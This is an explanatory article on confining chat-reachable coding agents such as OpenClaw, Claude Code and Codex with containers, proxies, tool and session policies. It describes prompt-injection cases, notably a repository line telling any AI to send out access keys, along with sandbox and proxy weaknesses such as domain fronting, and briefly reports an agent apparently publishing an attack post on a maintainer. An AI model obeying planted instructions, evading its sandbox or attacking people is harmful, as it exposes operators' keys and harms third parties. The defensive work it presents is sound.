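# Sandboxing autonomous coding agents: per-session containers, tool denylists and restrictive direct-message defaults

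## What does a coding agent reached by chat message do, and how can it cause harm?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a computer, such as running shell commands and editing files. It usually has all the access that its owner's user account has, so it can do damage directly, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns text, which does damage only if somebody acts on it. Three kinds of control limit the damage. A sandbox restricts which files, processes and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. A tool policy sets which tools the agent has. A direct-message (DM) policy sets whose messages the agent will act on.

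DM policies matter because some of these agents take instructions through chat apps. The best known is OpenClaw, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes as an open source agent tool that connects to several messaging platforms and runs on the user's own device. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025 as Warelay. He writes on the OpenClaw site that a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay" became Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. The software was called Clawdbot for most of January 2026, Moltbot from 27 January and OpenClaw from 30 January, so news reports from that month use all three names. By then it had more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026.

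### From a chat message to a command

The operator is the person who owns and configures an installation, and the host is the computer it runs on. Suppose the operator is away from her desk and asks her agent on WhatsApp to run the tests in the billing project and tell her what fails.

WhatsApp delivers the message to the gateway, a process that runs permanently on the host. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a design in which one gateway per host holds all the chat connections (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and others), and the operator's desktop app and command line connect to the same process. The gateway checks who sent the message and can reject it if the sender is a stranger. If the sender passes the check, the gateway assigns the message to a session, which is one conversation with its own history. The operator's conversation is the main session.

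OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides the rest of the route into context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. Context assembly comes first because a language model has no information about the conversation or the host beyond its input. The gateway therefore assembles one long text from standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the agent's skills, some files from the agent's working directory, the conversation so far and the new message. It sends that text to the model, which in most installations runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

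The model can reply in words or return a tool call, which freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes as a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) lists the basic tools as exec, read, write and edit. In its example, a user asks for a list of files and the model calls exec with the argument `{"command": "ls -la"}`. Exec is the most powerful of the four because it can run almost anything the operator could type into a terminal.

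OpenClaw's software, not the model, runs each tool call. It checks that the call has the right form, carries it out, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. The check covers only form, and a command that deletes the project has the same form as one that lists its files. In the billing example, the model might list the directory, start the tests and open the file that failed, with one tool call for each step. It then writes its answer, which the gateway passes to WhatsApp and saves in the session's transcript.

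The agent can do all of this with nobody watching, and as of October 2026 a single model attempt can run for up to 48 hours by default. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can also work unattended, so *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) goes too far in calling OpenClaw unique because it can decide and act without continuous human oversight. But because OpenClaw can be reached by chat, it is normal for the operator to be far from the host while commands run on it.

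Apart from the words of its reply, a model can affect the host only through tool calls, and the three controls apply at different points between the incoming message and the running command. The DM policy applies when the message arrives. The tool policy applies between the model and the tools. Exec approval also applies there, with a rule or a person checking a shell command before it runs. The command then runs inside the sandbox.

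### Four sources of harm

Shan and colleagues point out that a coding agent must be able to run shell commands to compile code, and to download and execute other people's scripts to install dependencies. Removing these dangerous abilities would also remove the useful ones. How they come to be misused varies from case to case.

In the simplest case, a stranger finds the agent's phone number or account name and messages it with a request. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* attributes most failures to this: "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." The stranger needs no technical skill. They can ask for a file, persuade the agent to reveal personal information, or ask about the machine and its network until they know enough to try something else.

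Hostile text in content the agent reads is harder to keep out, because the person giving the order may be legitimate. For example, the operator may ask for a summary of a web page, an email or a project's documentation in which an attacker has planted instructions without contacting the agent.

A model can also do harm without an attacker. It can misread a vague request and delete the wrong directory, or send a document to the wrong person. In a stranger case described by Willison, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution that had clearly come from an AI. The account that had submitted it replied with a link to a blog post attacking him for "prejudice". Willison thinks the account ran on OpenClaw. The agent seems to have acted on its own, though an outsider can't know what its operator had told it to do.

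The operator, or the agent acting for her, may also install malicious code. OpenClaw has two main kinds of extension. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for some task, and a plugin is code that runs inside the gateway process. Users share skills on a marketplace called ClawHub, which scans submissions for known patterns of abuse. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* still rates a malicious skill as high in likelihood and critical in impact, and acknowledges that nothing separates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges. Plugins deserve even more suspicion. Because a malicious plugin already runs inside the gateway, it doesn't have to persuade the model of anything, and rules about which tools the model may call don't restrict it. The ordinary software packages that a coding task installs carry a similar risk, but they run wherever the agent's commands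 run.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) divides the risks in nearly the same way. Its classes are prompt injection, harmful misoperation, extension supply-chain risk and deployment vulnerabilities, which include exposed services, weak authentication and insecure defaults. The last class overlaps with the unwelcome sender, since weak authentication is a problem mainly because of whom it lets in. The paper offers a framework but no measurements, so it doesn't show which class does the most damage in practice. It does usefully point out that the classes make each other worse. For example, text planted in a web page does far more harm through an agent that holds passwords and can run commands than through one that can only write summaries.

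### Why instructions do not reliably stop prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. An unwelcome sender can put it in a message to the agent. Text planted in content the agent reads can cause harm only through prompt injection.

Operators tell the model not to obey such text, and so does OpenClaw, which wraps outside content in boundary markers and labels it as untrusted. These warnings can fail because context assembly joins the operator's request, the system prompt, the contents of a downloaded file and the warning about that file into one text. The model has to infer from wording and position which parts carry authority. Training makes it better at this, but an attacker can still write text designed to mislead it. Shan and colleagues state that the agent cannot distinguish a legitimate request from injected content.

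In May 2026, OpenClaw told operators in its security guide that guardrails in the system prompt were "soft guidance only", which was a fair summary for a long time but is now somewhat too pessimistic. By September, OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* treated the choice of model as a meaningful defence. It cites a 2026 contest in which people made 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. The attacks had success rates of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors.

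The lower figure may understate the risk. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate excludes harmful actions done openly. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, 100 of them at 0.5% each would give about a 39% chance of at least one success. OpenClaw itself cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them. In the January announcement quoted in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026), Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry. A better model makes a successful attack less likely but does not reduce the damage it can do.

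### The order of defence and the trusted operator

OpenClaw's first defence is to control who can talk to the agent, and its second is to control where the agent can act and with which tools. The model ranks last as a defence because OpenClaw assumes that somebody will manage to manipulate it, so the design must limit the harm when that happens.

The same thinking produces a trust model that surprises people used to ordinary multi-user software. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares that agent's authority to use them. Each gateway has one trust boundary, which the May 2026 guide limited to one trusted operator. By July, OpenClaw had widened it to "a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other", with group chats as a supported use inside that boundary, though the principle changed less than the wording. The session key, a label that ties a message to its session,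 only routes the message to the right history and gives the sender no separate permissions. People who do not trust one another need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate hosts. OpenClaw also counts anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator.

This also determines what OpenClaw accepts as a security flaw. The project closes a report without action if it shows only that injected text steered the model, and not that the text got past an access rule, a tool policy or a sandbox. This is consistent with the design, which already assumes that the model can be manipulated. However, a count of OpenClaw's acknowledged vulnerabilities therefore leaves out this kind of attack, which is perhaps the one an operator is most likely to face.

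### One installation and what it holds

In this example, a freelance developer runs a single gateway on her everyday computer. She has not switched on the opt-in sandbox, so the exec tool runs commands directly on the host. Her agent encounters four situations in a week.

- From her own WhatsApp chat, the main session, she asks it to tidy up files and run the billing tests. She is entitled to everything she asks for, and the only danger is that the model gets something wrong.
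- A stranger who has come across the number sends a direct message and asks what is in her documents folder.
- She has added the agent to a group chat with four colleagues. She trusts them well enough, but they paste in logs, links and forwarded messages from people she has never met.
- She asks the agent, again from her own chat, to fix a bug in a public code repository. The repository's documentation contains a line, addressed to any AI assistant that reads it, with an order to send the machine's access keys to an outside address.

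The repository task is harder to guard against because the operator herself sends it, so a rule about who may message the agent would not block it. Fixing the bug also requires both reading the repository and running commands.

An attacker who got through by any of these routes would find a good deal on the host:

- Keys. These include the developer's SSH keys for logging in to other machines, passwords and tokens in environment variables, and the credentials with which the gateway pays for its model. A stolen key goes on working after the agent has stopped.
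- Files. Besides her source code and private documents there are the agent's own transcripts. OpenClaw's May 2026 guide puts these in ordinary files on the disk, readable by any process with access to that directory, and they may repeat anything she has ever told the agent.
- Chat accounts. The gateway stores the login data for WhatsApp and the tokens for its bots. Even without stealing those, an attacker can use the agent as a mouthpiece: according to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the message tool can by default send to other conversations and on other chat services. Her clients would receive a message that seems to come from her.
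- The gateway's configuration. It holds the DM policy, the tool policy and the sandbox settings, so whoever can change it can weaken all three controls for every later session. An entry in a public database of software flaws, OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, concerns a version in which a model under an attacker's influence could make such changes permanent, including changes to how commands run.

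## How does a container confine the commands an agent runs?

Suppose the freelance developer turns on OpenClaw's sandbox for every session and asks again, from WhatsApp, for the billing tests. The gateway still runs on her host, but when the model returns an exec call, the gateway passes the command to Docker, a program for running containers, which runs it inside a container. In the July 2026 design described in OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the tools that read, write and edit files also run in the container.

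A container is a set of ordinary processes that run under extra restrictions from the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call, a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or send data. The kernel can therefore apply these restrictions to the command the model chose and to every script that command starts, whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

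### What the kernel does for a container

The kernel first gives the container its own namespaces, which are private versions of things that programs on a computer normally share. The container's mount namespace holds a separate tree of directories, which Docker fills from an image, a packaged file system with the tools the agent needs. The developer's SSH keys aren't in that tree, so a command can't read them. The process namespace contains only the container's processes, which prevents a command from inspecting or stopping the gateway.

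Control groups limit how much of the machine a command can use, which namespaces don't do. The kernel tracks the memory, processor time and processes that the container uses and limits each. If a bug in one of the billing tests keeps starting new processes, the kernel stops creating them at the limit, and the developer's computer stays usable.

Linux also divides the powers of its administrator account, root, into several dozen capabilities. NET_ADMIN, for example, covers changes to the network configuration, and SYS_ADMIN covers many operations, including mounting disks. Docker can start a container without any capabilities. Even if an installation script from the public repository then becomes root inside the container, it can't mount the host's disk.

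Programs such as `sudo` normally run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them. A setting called no-new-privileges stops the kernel from granting those privileges. If a package fails to install and the model retries the command with `sudo`, the command gets no extra privileges.

Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, rejects particular requests that a program makes to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a test run needs only some of them. Docker's standard filter blocks about 44, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*. It rejects, for example, a malicious package's attempt to load its own code into the kernel. An operator can also write a stricter filter.

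The kernel can also mount the container's root file system read-only, so that a command from the hostile repository cannot replace `git` with a tampered version that later commands would run. This matters because a container usually outlives a single command. OpenClaw's default image, for example, starts a process that only sleeps, which keeps the container available for later tool calls.

Finally, Docker can give the container a network namespace with no outside connection. If the planted line in the repository's documentation leads the model to try sending the machine's access keys to an outside address, both the address lookup and any direct connection will fail.

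Blocking network access also interferes with ordinary work such as installing packages, which usually have to be downloaded. OpenClaw lets the operator specify a setup command that runs once after Docker creates the container, but installing packages this way requires network access, a writable root filesystem and the root user. These are settings of the container, so all three restrictions stay off after setup ends. The operator can avoid this by building an image that already contains the packages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described in June 2026 how the hosted version of Codex separates setup from the agent's work. The setup phase has network access and any secrets the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access.

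### One launch command, setting by setting

The command below starts a container for one run of the billing tests. It is based on an example from Anthropic, with resource limits from OpenClaw's *Configuration*.

```bash
docker run \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=100m \
  --network none \
  --memory 1g --cpus 1 --pids-limit 256 \
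  -v /home/dev/billing:/workspace:rw \
  --workdir /workspace \
  agent-image npm test
```

| Setting | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `--user 1000:1000` | Runs the tests as an ordinary user instead of root |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes every capability |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Makes `sudo` and similar programs useless for gaining privileges |
| `--read-only` | Prevents changes to the file system that came with the image |
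| `--tmpfs /tmp:...` | Provides 100 MB of scratch space in memory, which disappears when the container stops; `noexec` prevents programs from running there |
| `--network none` | Leaves out any connection to other machines |
| `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | Set the control-group ceilings: 1 GB of memory, one processor, 256 processes |
| `-v /home/dev/billing:/workspace:rw` | Makes the billing project visible inside the container, with permission to change it |
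| `--workdir /workspace` | Starts the command in the project's directory |
| `agent-image npm test` | Names the image and the command to run |

The command has no seccomp option, so Docker's standard filter applies.

OpenClaw builds a similar command from its configuration. According to its July documentation, a Docker sandbox by default has no network, a read-only root filesystem and no capabilities. A longer listing, published by September, adds an ordinary user and the resource limits, and describes the values as real defaults. Some of them must be examples, because the same listing contains a setup command that installs packages, which requires a network and a writable root filesystem. An operator who depends on a memory limit should therefore check it on a running container.

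The bind mount deserves the most attention because it deliberately gives the container access to part of the host. Anthropic's original example mounts the code read-only, which is enough for a review but not for a bug fix. With write access, the agent can repair the billing project, but it can also delete it from the host. Even read-only access exposes the directory's contents, which often include passwords in files such as `.env`.

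OpenClaw rejects some bind mounts by default, including system directories, common credential locations such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`, and the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker. It resolves symbolic links before checking, so it also rejects a harmless-looking path that leads to one of these places. The Docker socket is on the list because access to it effectively gives access to the host, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns.

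Anthropic's example also mounts a socket that leads to a network proxy on the host, because all of Claude Code runs inside that container and has to reach the model. OpenClaw's gateway calls the model from outside its containers, so they can run without a network. They also don't inherit the gateway's environment variables or the keys in them. But because the gateway runs outside the containers, they don't confine its plugins, including malicious ones.

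### The shared kernel and the alternatives

The host's kernel enforces these restrictions and also carries out the system calls that commands in the container are permitted to make. A flaw in the kernel could let a malicious program take control of it, and the namespaces and filters would then no longer protect the host. Dropping capabilities and filtering system calls reduce the amount of kernel code a program can reach, but every program needs some of it. On a Mac, the host is better protected because Docker runs its Linux containers inside a virtual machine, and they share only that machine's kernel.

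How much this matters depends on the source of the harm. A malicious package might exploit a kernel flaw, but a model that deletes the wrong directory does not, and neither does a planted instruction to reveal a key. OpenClaw describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary" but says it limits the damage when the model does something foolish, which seems a fair description of a container.

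Lighter sandboxes work without Docker. Bubblewrap, a Linux program, creates namespaces around a single command and needs no image. Seatbelt, part of macOS, checks a program's file and network requests against a profile of permitted actions. Both start a command with very little delay and let it use the compilers, libraries and other tools already on the host, which is convenient for developers. Both also share the host's kernel. The default security policy of Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevents Bubblewrap from creating namespaces, so it may need some setup first.

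Google's gVisor keeps the container but places another program between it and the host's kernel. This program intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, so an attacker would first have to break gVisor and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. The slowdown depends on the work. Anthropic puts it at almost nothing for pure computation, about a factor of two for simple system calls, and between 10 and 200 times for programs that open and close files very heavily. A coding agent that installs thousands of small package files comes close to that last case.

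A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization features separate it from the host. A flaw in that kernel does not directly endanger the host, but a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, can. Some virtual machines now start quickly. Anthropic says Firecracker, which runs stripped-down "microVMs", can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

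| Technology | Kernel that handles system calls | Strength, as Anthropic rates it | Performance cost | Convenience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bubblewrap or Seatbelt | The host's | Good | Very low, with no image to start | Uses the host's own tools |
| Container | The host's | Depends on the setup | Low | Needs Docker and an image |
| gVisor | Mostly gVisor's replacement | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high, mainly for file access | Needs Docker and an extra runtime |
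| Virtual machine | Its own | Excellent if set up correctly | High in general, though microVMs start quickly | Takes the most effort to set up |

Anthropic does not support the judgements in the strength column with tests, and the lightest option, which it rates "good", is its own product. It rates gVisor and virtual machines equally here, although its *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation.

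Ready-made products such as Docker Sandboxes remove some of the effort. According to Docker, each sandbox has its own kernel, and the agent has no direct path to the host's processes or to its files outside the project. Docker (2026) showed OpenClaw running in one in February. However, the separate kernel does not affect connections that the product opens on purpose. The agent still gets the project files, and it can ask the host to sign things with the developer's SSH keys without having access to the keys.

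### Claude Code's two boundaries

Anthropic chose the lightest approach for everyday use of Claude Code. *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox that runs shell commands under bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. It restricts access to files and network connections separately.

By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project's directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. According to Anthropic's documentation in June 2026, it can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. Credential files in `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws` are therefore readable unless the user blocks them. The list of permitted network domains starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain.

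The file and network restrictions each offer little protection alone. Suppose the developer gives the repository task to Claude Code and it follows the planted order. With only the file restrictions, a command could read her SSH key and send it to any server. If only the network were restricted, a command could alter a program or startup file that later runs outside the sandbox, bypassing the network restrictions. In October 2026, Anthropic still warned users about this second danger if they switch off the file restrictions but keep the network ones.

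Because sandboxed commands can read keys by default, only the network boundary prevents them from sending those keys out. The 2025 announcement claimed that a compromised Claude Code could not steal SSH keys, which is true only if an attacker cannot receive them through any permitted domain. The later documentation is more careful, describing the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary". By October 2026, the sandbox also had a setting that blocks access to listed credential files and removes listed environment variables, which sandboxed commands otherwise inherit.

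Claude Code's sandbox covers less of the agent than OpenClaw's does. The built-in Read, Edit, Write and WebFetch tools run outside it and follow permission rules instead. A sandbox rule that denies reads of `~/.ssh` therefore doesn't stop the Read tool from opening that directory. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (separate programs that give the agent more tools) run with the user's full access. The user can confine all of these by running Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

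Commands can also run outside the sandbox. When a command fails because of a sandbox restriction, the model may request an unsandboxed retry. In the ordinary manual mode, the user has to approve the retry unless an existing rule already allows the command, in which case it runs without a prompt. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox by default. An operator who relies on the sandbox needs both the setting that disables unsandboxed retries and the one that makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable.

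### How a proxy filters the network

The usual compromise between no network access and open access is a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox. On Linux, the sandboxed command runs in its own network namespace, and its traffic can leave only through a local socket connected to the proxy. To download a package, the command sends the proxy a request to connect to the package registry by name. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy opens the connection and relays the encrypted data in both directions.

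The sandbox forces outside traffic through a proxy by removing every other route. Many programs use a proxy if an environment variable specifies one, but some ignore the variable and connect directly. In the sandbox, a direct connection to an outside host fails.

The proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the hostname the program supplies, and by default it does not decrypt the traffic. A hostile program can sometimes exploit this through domain fronting, where it gives the proxy a permitted hostname but sends an encrypted request for a different site on the same infrastructure. A proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts traffic can catch the mismatch, but the operator must then install the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox, and the proxy can see everything the agent sends.

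A developer who allows `github.com` so that the agent can fetch code also allows access to a site where anyone, including an attacker, can open an account and receive data. Anthropic gives GitHub as an example of a domain that is too broad, but many users will presumably allow it anyway because a coding agent that can't reach it is of limited use.

A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding it. In the hosted version of Claude Code, a git proxy holds the user's GitHub credentials. Commands in the sandbox have only a limited credential, and the proxy checks each push before forwarding it, for example to confirm that it goes to the configured branch. Malicious code can still misuse whatever access the proxy grants during the session, but it can't steal the user's GitHub credentials, because they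 are kept outside the sandbox.

### The 84% fall in permission prompts

Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal usage. It did not say how many people or tasks this covered, over what period, or how it made the comparison. The reduction comes from the sandbox's auto-allow mode, in which most commands that stay within the sandbox's boundaries run without a prompt. The other mode keeps the ordinary prompts, so it is unlikely to produce the same reduction.

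The figure measures interruptions and is not direct evidence about attacks or accidents. Anthropic argues that fewer interruptions improve safety because people who must approve everything stop reading what they approve. This is plausible, since a developer who used to see 100 prompts a day and now sees 16 may well read the 16 more carefully. It would take a different measurement to show whether she does, and whether any of the 84 missing prompts would have led her to stop something harmful.

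### Codex and OpenShell

OpenAI's Codex uses much the same mechanisms, with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap plus a seccomp filter on Linux. It also has a sandbox for Windows, whereas Claude Code's sandbox works there only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, from June 2026, the boundary covers both commands and Codex's built-in file operations, so Codex has no equivalent of Claude Code's unsandboxed Read tool.

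In its usual mode, Codex lets commands write within the project but gives them no network access. It also protects some directories inside the project, including `.git`, which holds git's history and can hold scripts that run automatically later. This prevents a sandboxed command from planting a script there that the developer would later trigger. Committing also writes to `.git`, so this protection presumably leads to more approval requests.

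Turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted outbound connections unless the user also turns on a separate proxy feature, which is off by default. With the proxy on, commands can reach only the outside domains the user has listed, and deny rules override allow rules. By default, the proxy also blocks local network addresses and public-looking hostnames that resolve to private addresses. OpenAI calls the hostname check best-effort and advises additional lower-level controls for anyone who expects attackers to manipulate hostname lookups.

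NVIDIA's OpenShell is closer to OpenClaw's situation because it can run the agent's tools on a remote machine. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a package that puts OpenClaw under OpenShell's control, with a policy file covering file and network access. If the agent tries to reach an unlisted host, OpenShell holds the request and shows it to the operator in a terminal. An approval lasts for the session, and a permanent change requires an edit to the policy file. In Claude Code, as of June, approving a domain added it to the allowed list for the future. OpenShell's arrangement is less convenient but leaves fewer forgotten permissions. It also requires somebody at a terminal to answer, and the developer asking for her tests over WhatsApp isn't at one.

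The default policy permits GitHub and the npm package registry, so it leaves open the same kind of route as a Claude Code allowlist that includes `github.com`. Running the tools remotely doesn't necessarily keep their results off the host either. According to OpenClaw's documentation for release 2026.6.9, its connection to OpenShell by default copies the project to the sandbox before each command and copies the changes back afterwards. If a command damages or tampers with the code in the sandbox, the altered files return to the developer's computer.

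## What does each session get to itself, and what do sessions share?

The freelance developer's own WhatsApp chat and the group chat with her colleagues are separate sessions, so the gateway keeps a separate history for each. When a colleague asks for something in the group, the model's input contains the group's earlier messages but not the developer's private ones. However, with the sandbox off, commands from both chats run under the developer's user account and can open the same files. If she turns the sandbox on for every session and leaves the other settings alone, commands from both chats run in the same container.

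OpenClaw controls conversation history and command execution separately. A session key determines which history a message joins, and the sandbox's mode and scope determine where the resulting commands run. Two people can therefore have private conversations with an agent while sharing every file it works on.

### Which history a message joins

According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, each group chat and each room has its own session by default, and a scheduled job starts a new one each time it runs. Direct messages all go to the main session. This suits a single owner who wants one continuous conversation across apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. If a second person can also message the agent, both people share that session, and OpenClaw warned in April 2026 that "Alice's private messages would be visible to Bob."

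The setting `session.dmScope` changes how direct messages share a history:

| Value | Direct messages that share one history |
| --- | --- |
| `main` (default) | All of them, whoever sent them |
| `per-peer` | Those from one sender, across chat apps |
| `per-channel-peer` | Those from one sender on one chat app |
| `per-account-channel-peer` | Those from one sender to one of the agent's accounts on one chat app |

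OpenClaw recommends `per-channel-peer` for an inbox with several senders. If one person writes from two apps, the operator can link the identities so they share a history again.

The default for new installations has changed at least twice. An earlier OpenClaw release made the command-line setup choose `per-channel-peer` for new configurations. By September 2026, OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* described a setup that leaves the value unset, so `main` applies. Operators who never touched the setting may therefore have different behaviour, depending on when they installed the software. `openclaw security audit` recommends separate histories if it detects direct messages from several people.

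An operator can also merge groups into the main session, either all of them by setting `session.groupScope` to `main` or a single room with a routing rule.

### Why a session key grants no authority

The gateway derives the session key from a message's origin. The main session's key is `agent:<agentId>:main`. Under the `per-peer` setting, the key takes the form `agent:<agentId>:direct:<peerId>`, according to it-huset's *Session Management*, a third-party guide. The key only selects a history, and OpenClaw describes keys as "routing selectors, not authorization tokens".

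Suppose the developer lets a client message her agent and gives him a separate history. The client can't scroll through her conversation, and the model won't accidentally quote it to him. But he shares the agent's authority to use its tools, so if the agent can run commands on the host, he can ask it to read her documents folder. OpenClaw calls this separation a "messaging-context" boundary, not a boundary on control of the host.

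The histories aren't isolated from each other either. Sessions share the notes in `MEMORY.md` and a `memory` folder, both kept in the agent's workspace (its working directory on the host). A compromised session that can write to those notes can leave instructions for a later conversation to read. An optional setting also lets the agent search its other private conversations for relevant passages. By default, it doesn't search group conversations or bring passages into them.

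The session tools are a more direct route, since they let the model list other sessions, read their histories and send them messages. In the OpenClaw configuration listing from September, the sandbox allows these tools by default. This makes sense because the gateway holds the histories and a container can't reach them as files. A visibility setting limits which sessions the tools can target, so an operator who wants to keep histories private needs to check both that setting and `dmScope`.

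Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes a feature, on by default in supported versions, that lets Claude list and message the user's other sessions on the same machine. This makes it easier to divide up work, but it also lets text from one session enter another.

### Which sessions run in the sandbox

The sandbox mode has three values. With `off`, the default, commands run on the host. With `non-main`, OpenClaw sandboxes every session except the agent's main one, and with `all`, it sandboxes every session.

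The `non-main` setting runs the operator's own chat outside the container, on the assumption that it is safe. That assumption fails for the developer's repository task, which she sends from her own chat. Her colleagues' group, which perhaps worried her more, runs in a container. But if the planted line in the documentation takes over the model during the repository task, the commands that follow run directly on her computer, where her SSH keys are stored.

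The default `dmScope` makes this worse because it puts all direct messages in the main session. Under `non-main`, a client she has approved can therefore also have commands run on the host. The same presumably applies to a group she has merged into the main session, because `groupScope` changes the session key and the mode depends on that key. An operator who chooses `non-main` for an agent that several people use should separate their direct messages first, or use `all`.

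OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* describes two exceptions to the sandbox mode. First, an administrator can exempt one idle chat from the sandbox. The exemption survives restarts and resets of the chat, so it could easily outlast the reason for it. A copy forked from the chat doesn't inherit it. Second, an operator who shares a gateway can give some users a role that requires a sandbox. Sessions that those users create run in a sandbox even when the mode is `off`. Nobody can exempt these sessions, and elevated mode, which otherwise lets the exec tool run outside the sandbox, can't bypass the requirement. If the sandbox is unavailable, OpenClaw refuses to run the commands.

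Modes, roles and exemptions interact, so the configuration file alone may not show where a session runs. The command `openclaw sandbox explain --session <key>` reports this for a particular session.

### One container per session or per agent?

The scope setting determines which sandboxed sessions share a container. `session` gives each session its own container, `agent` gives each agent one for all its sessions, and `shared` uses a single container for the sandboxed sessions of all agents.

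The current default is `agent`. OpenClaw's *feat: add sandbox scope default*, a source code change from January 2026, made `agent` the value used when the configuration names no scope. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), the release notes from the same month, lists the new default among the highlights. OpenClaw's documentation wrongly gave the default as `session` on 9 January and still did on 24 February. The official package of June 2026 listed `agent`. So for at least six weeks, an operator who turned on the sandbox and trusted the documentation would have believed that each conversation had its own container when they all shared one.

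Some operators would have avoided the error by luck. The February page's example configuration explicitly set the scope to `session`, so anyone who copied it got separate containers. The January code also still supported an older setting, `perSession: true`, which gave each session its own container.

Under `agent`, the developer's sandboxed chats share several things that they would not share under `session`:

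- The workspace. OpenClaw copies incoming attachments into it, so a document that a colleague posts in the group becomes readable from her other chats. A script altered during the group's work is still altered when she next runs it.
- Running processes. The container's process namespace doesn't hide one chat's background process from another chat in the same container.
- Scratch space and resource limits. If the group's tests use up the container's memory, her own tests fail too.

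A gateway hosts one agent by default. In that case, the `agent` and `shared` settings both put all ordinary sandboxed sessions into a single container, and they differ only if the operator adds a second agent. OpenClaw's documentation warns of "no cross-session isolation" only for `shared`, which understates how much sessions share under `agent`.

The change doesn't weaken the isolation between the container and the host, so a command still can't read the host's SSH keys. It also makes files that the agent created in one chat available in the next, and the computer runs fewer containers. That seems a reasonable trade-off for one person with one agent. `session` is the better choice for an agent that also serves a group whose members paste in text from strangers, but the operator has to select it explicitly.

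For users whose role requires a sandbox, OpenClaw gives each recognised profile a separate environment whatever the scope, so two guests on the same agent can't share a container. Sessions that the same profile creates share one environment, even when the scope is `session`.

### How host files enter the container

If no sandbox is running, an agent's workspace is only the directory in which its commands start. As OpenClaw (2026) warns, absolute paths can still reach the rest of the host. The sandbox turns the workspace into something that the operator can include or leave out, using the setting `workspaceAccess`, which OpenClaw's *Workspace access* explains:

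| Value | What the container gets |
| --- | --- |
| `none` (default) | A private, writable workspace, stored on the host under `~/.openclaw/sandboxes`; the agent's own workspace stays hidden |
| `ro` | The agent's workspace at `/agent`, for reading only; OpenClaw also disables its file-editing tools |
| `rw` | The agent's workspace at `/workspace`, for reading and writing |

The private workspace may already contain files when it is created. OpenClaw copies in the skills that the agent may use, and the January code seeded a new sandbox workspace from the agent's own workspace.

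With `rw`, all of an agent's sessions mount the same workspace, even if they run in separate containers. A compromised group session could therefore change `MEMORY.md` or a project file that other sessions use. OpenClaw reduces `rw` to `ro` for users whose role requires a sandbox, to stop guests from sharing a writable workspace.

The operator can give the container access to other host directories by adding bind mounts such as `/home/dev/billing:/billing:rw`. If the operator leaves out the final `rw` or `ro`, the container gets write access, according to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*. The access setting applies to every process in the container, including scripts that the model's command starts. OpenClaw's *Multiple folders for one agent* gives this as the reason for using mounts instead of a list of permitted paths, because OpenClaw could check its own file tools against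 such a list, but a shell command could open files without going through that check.

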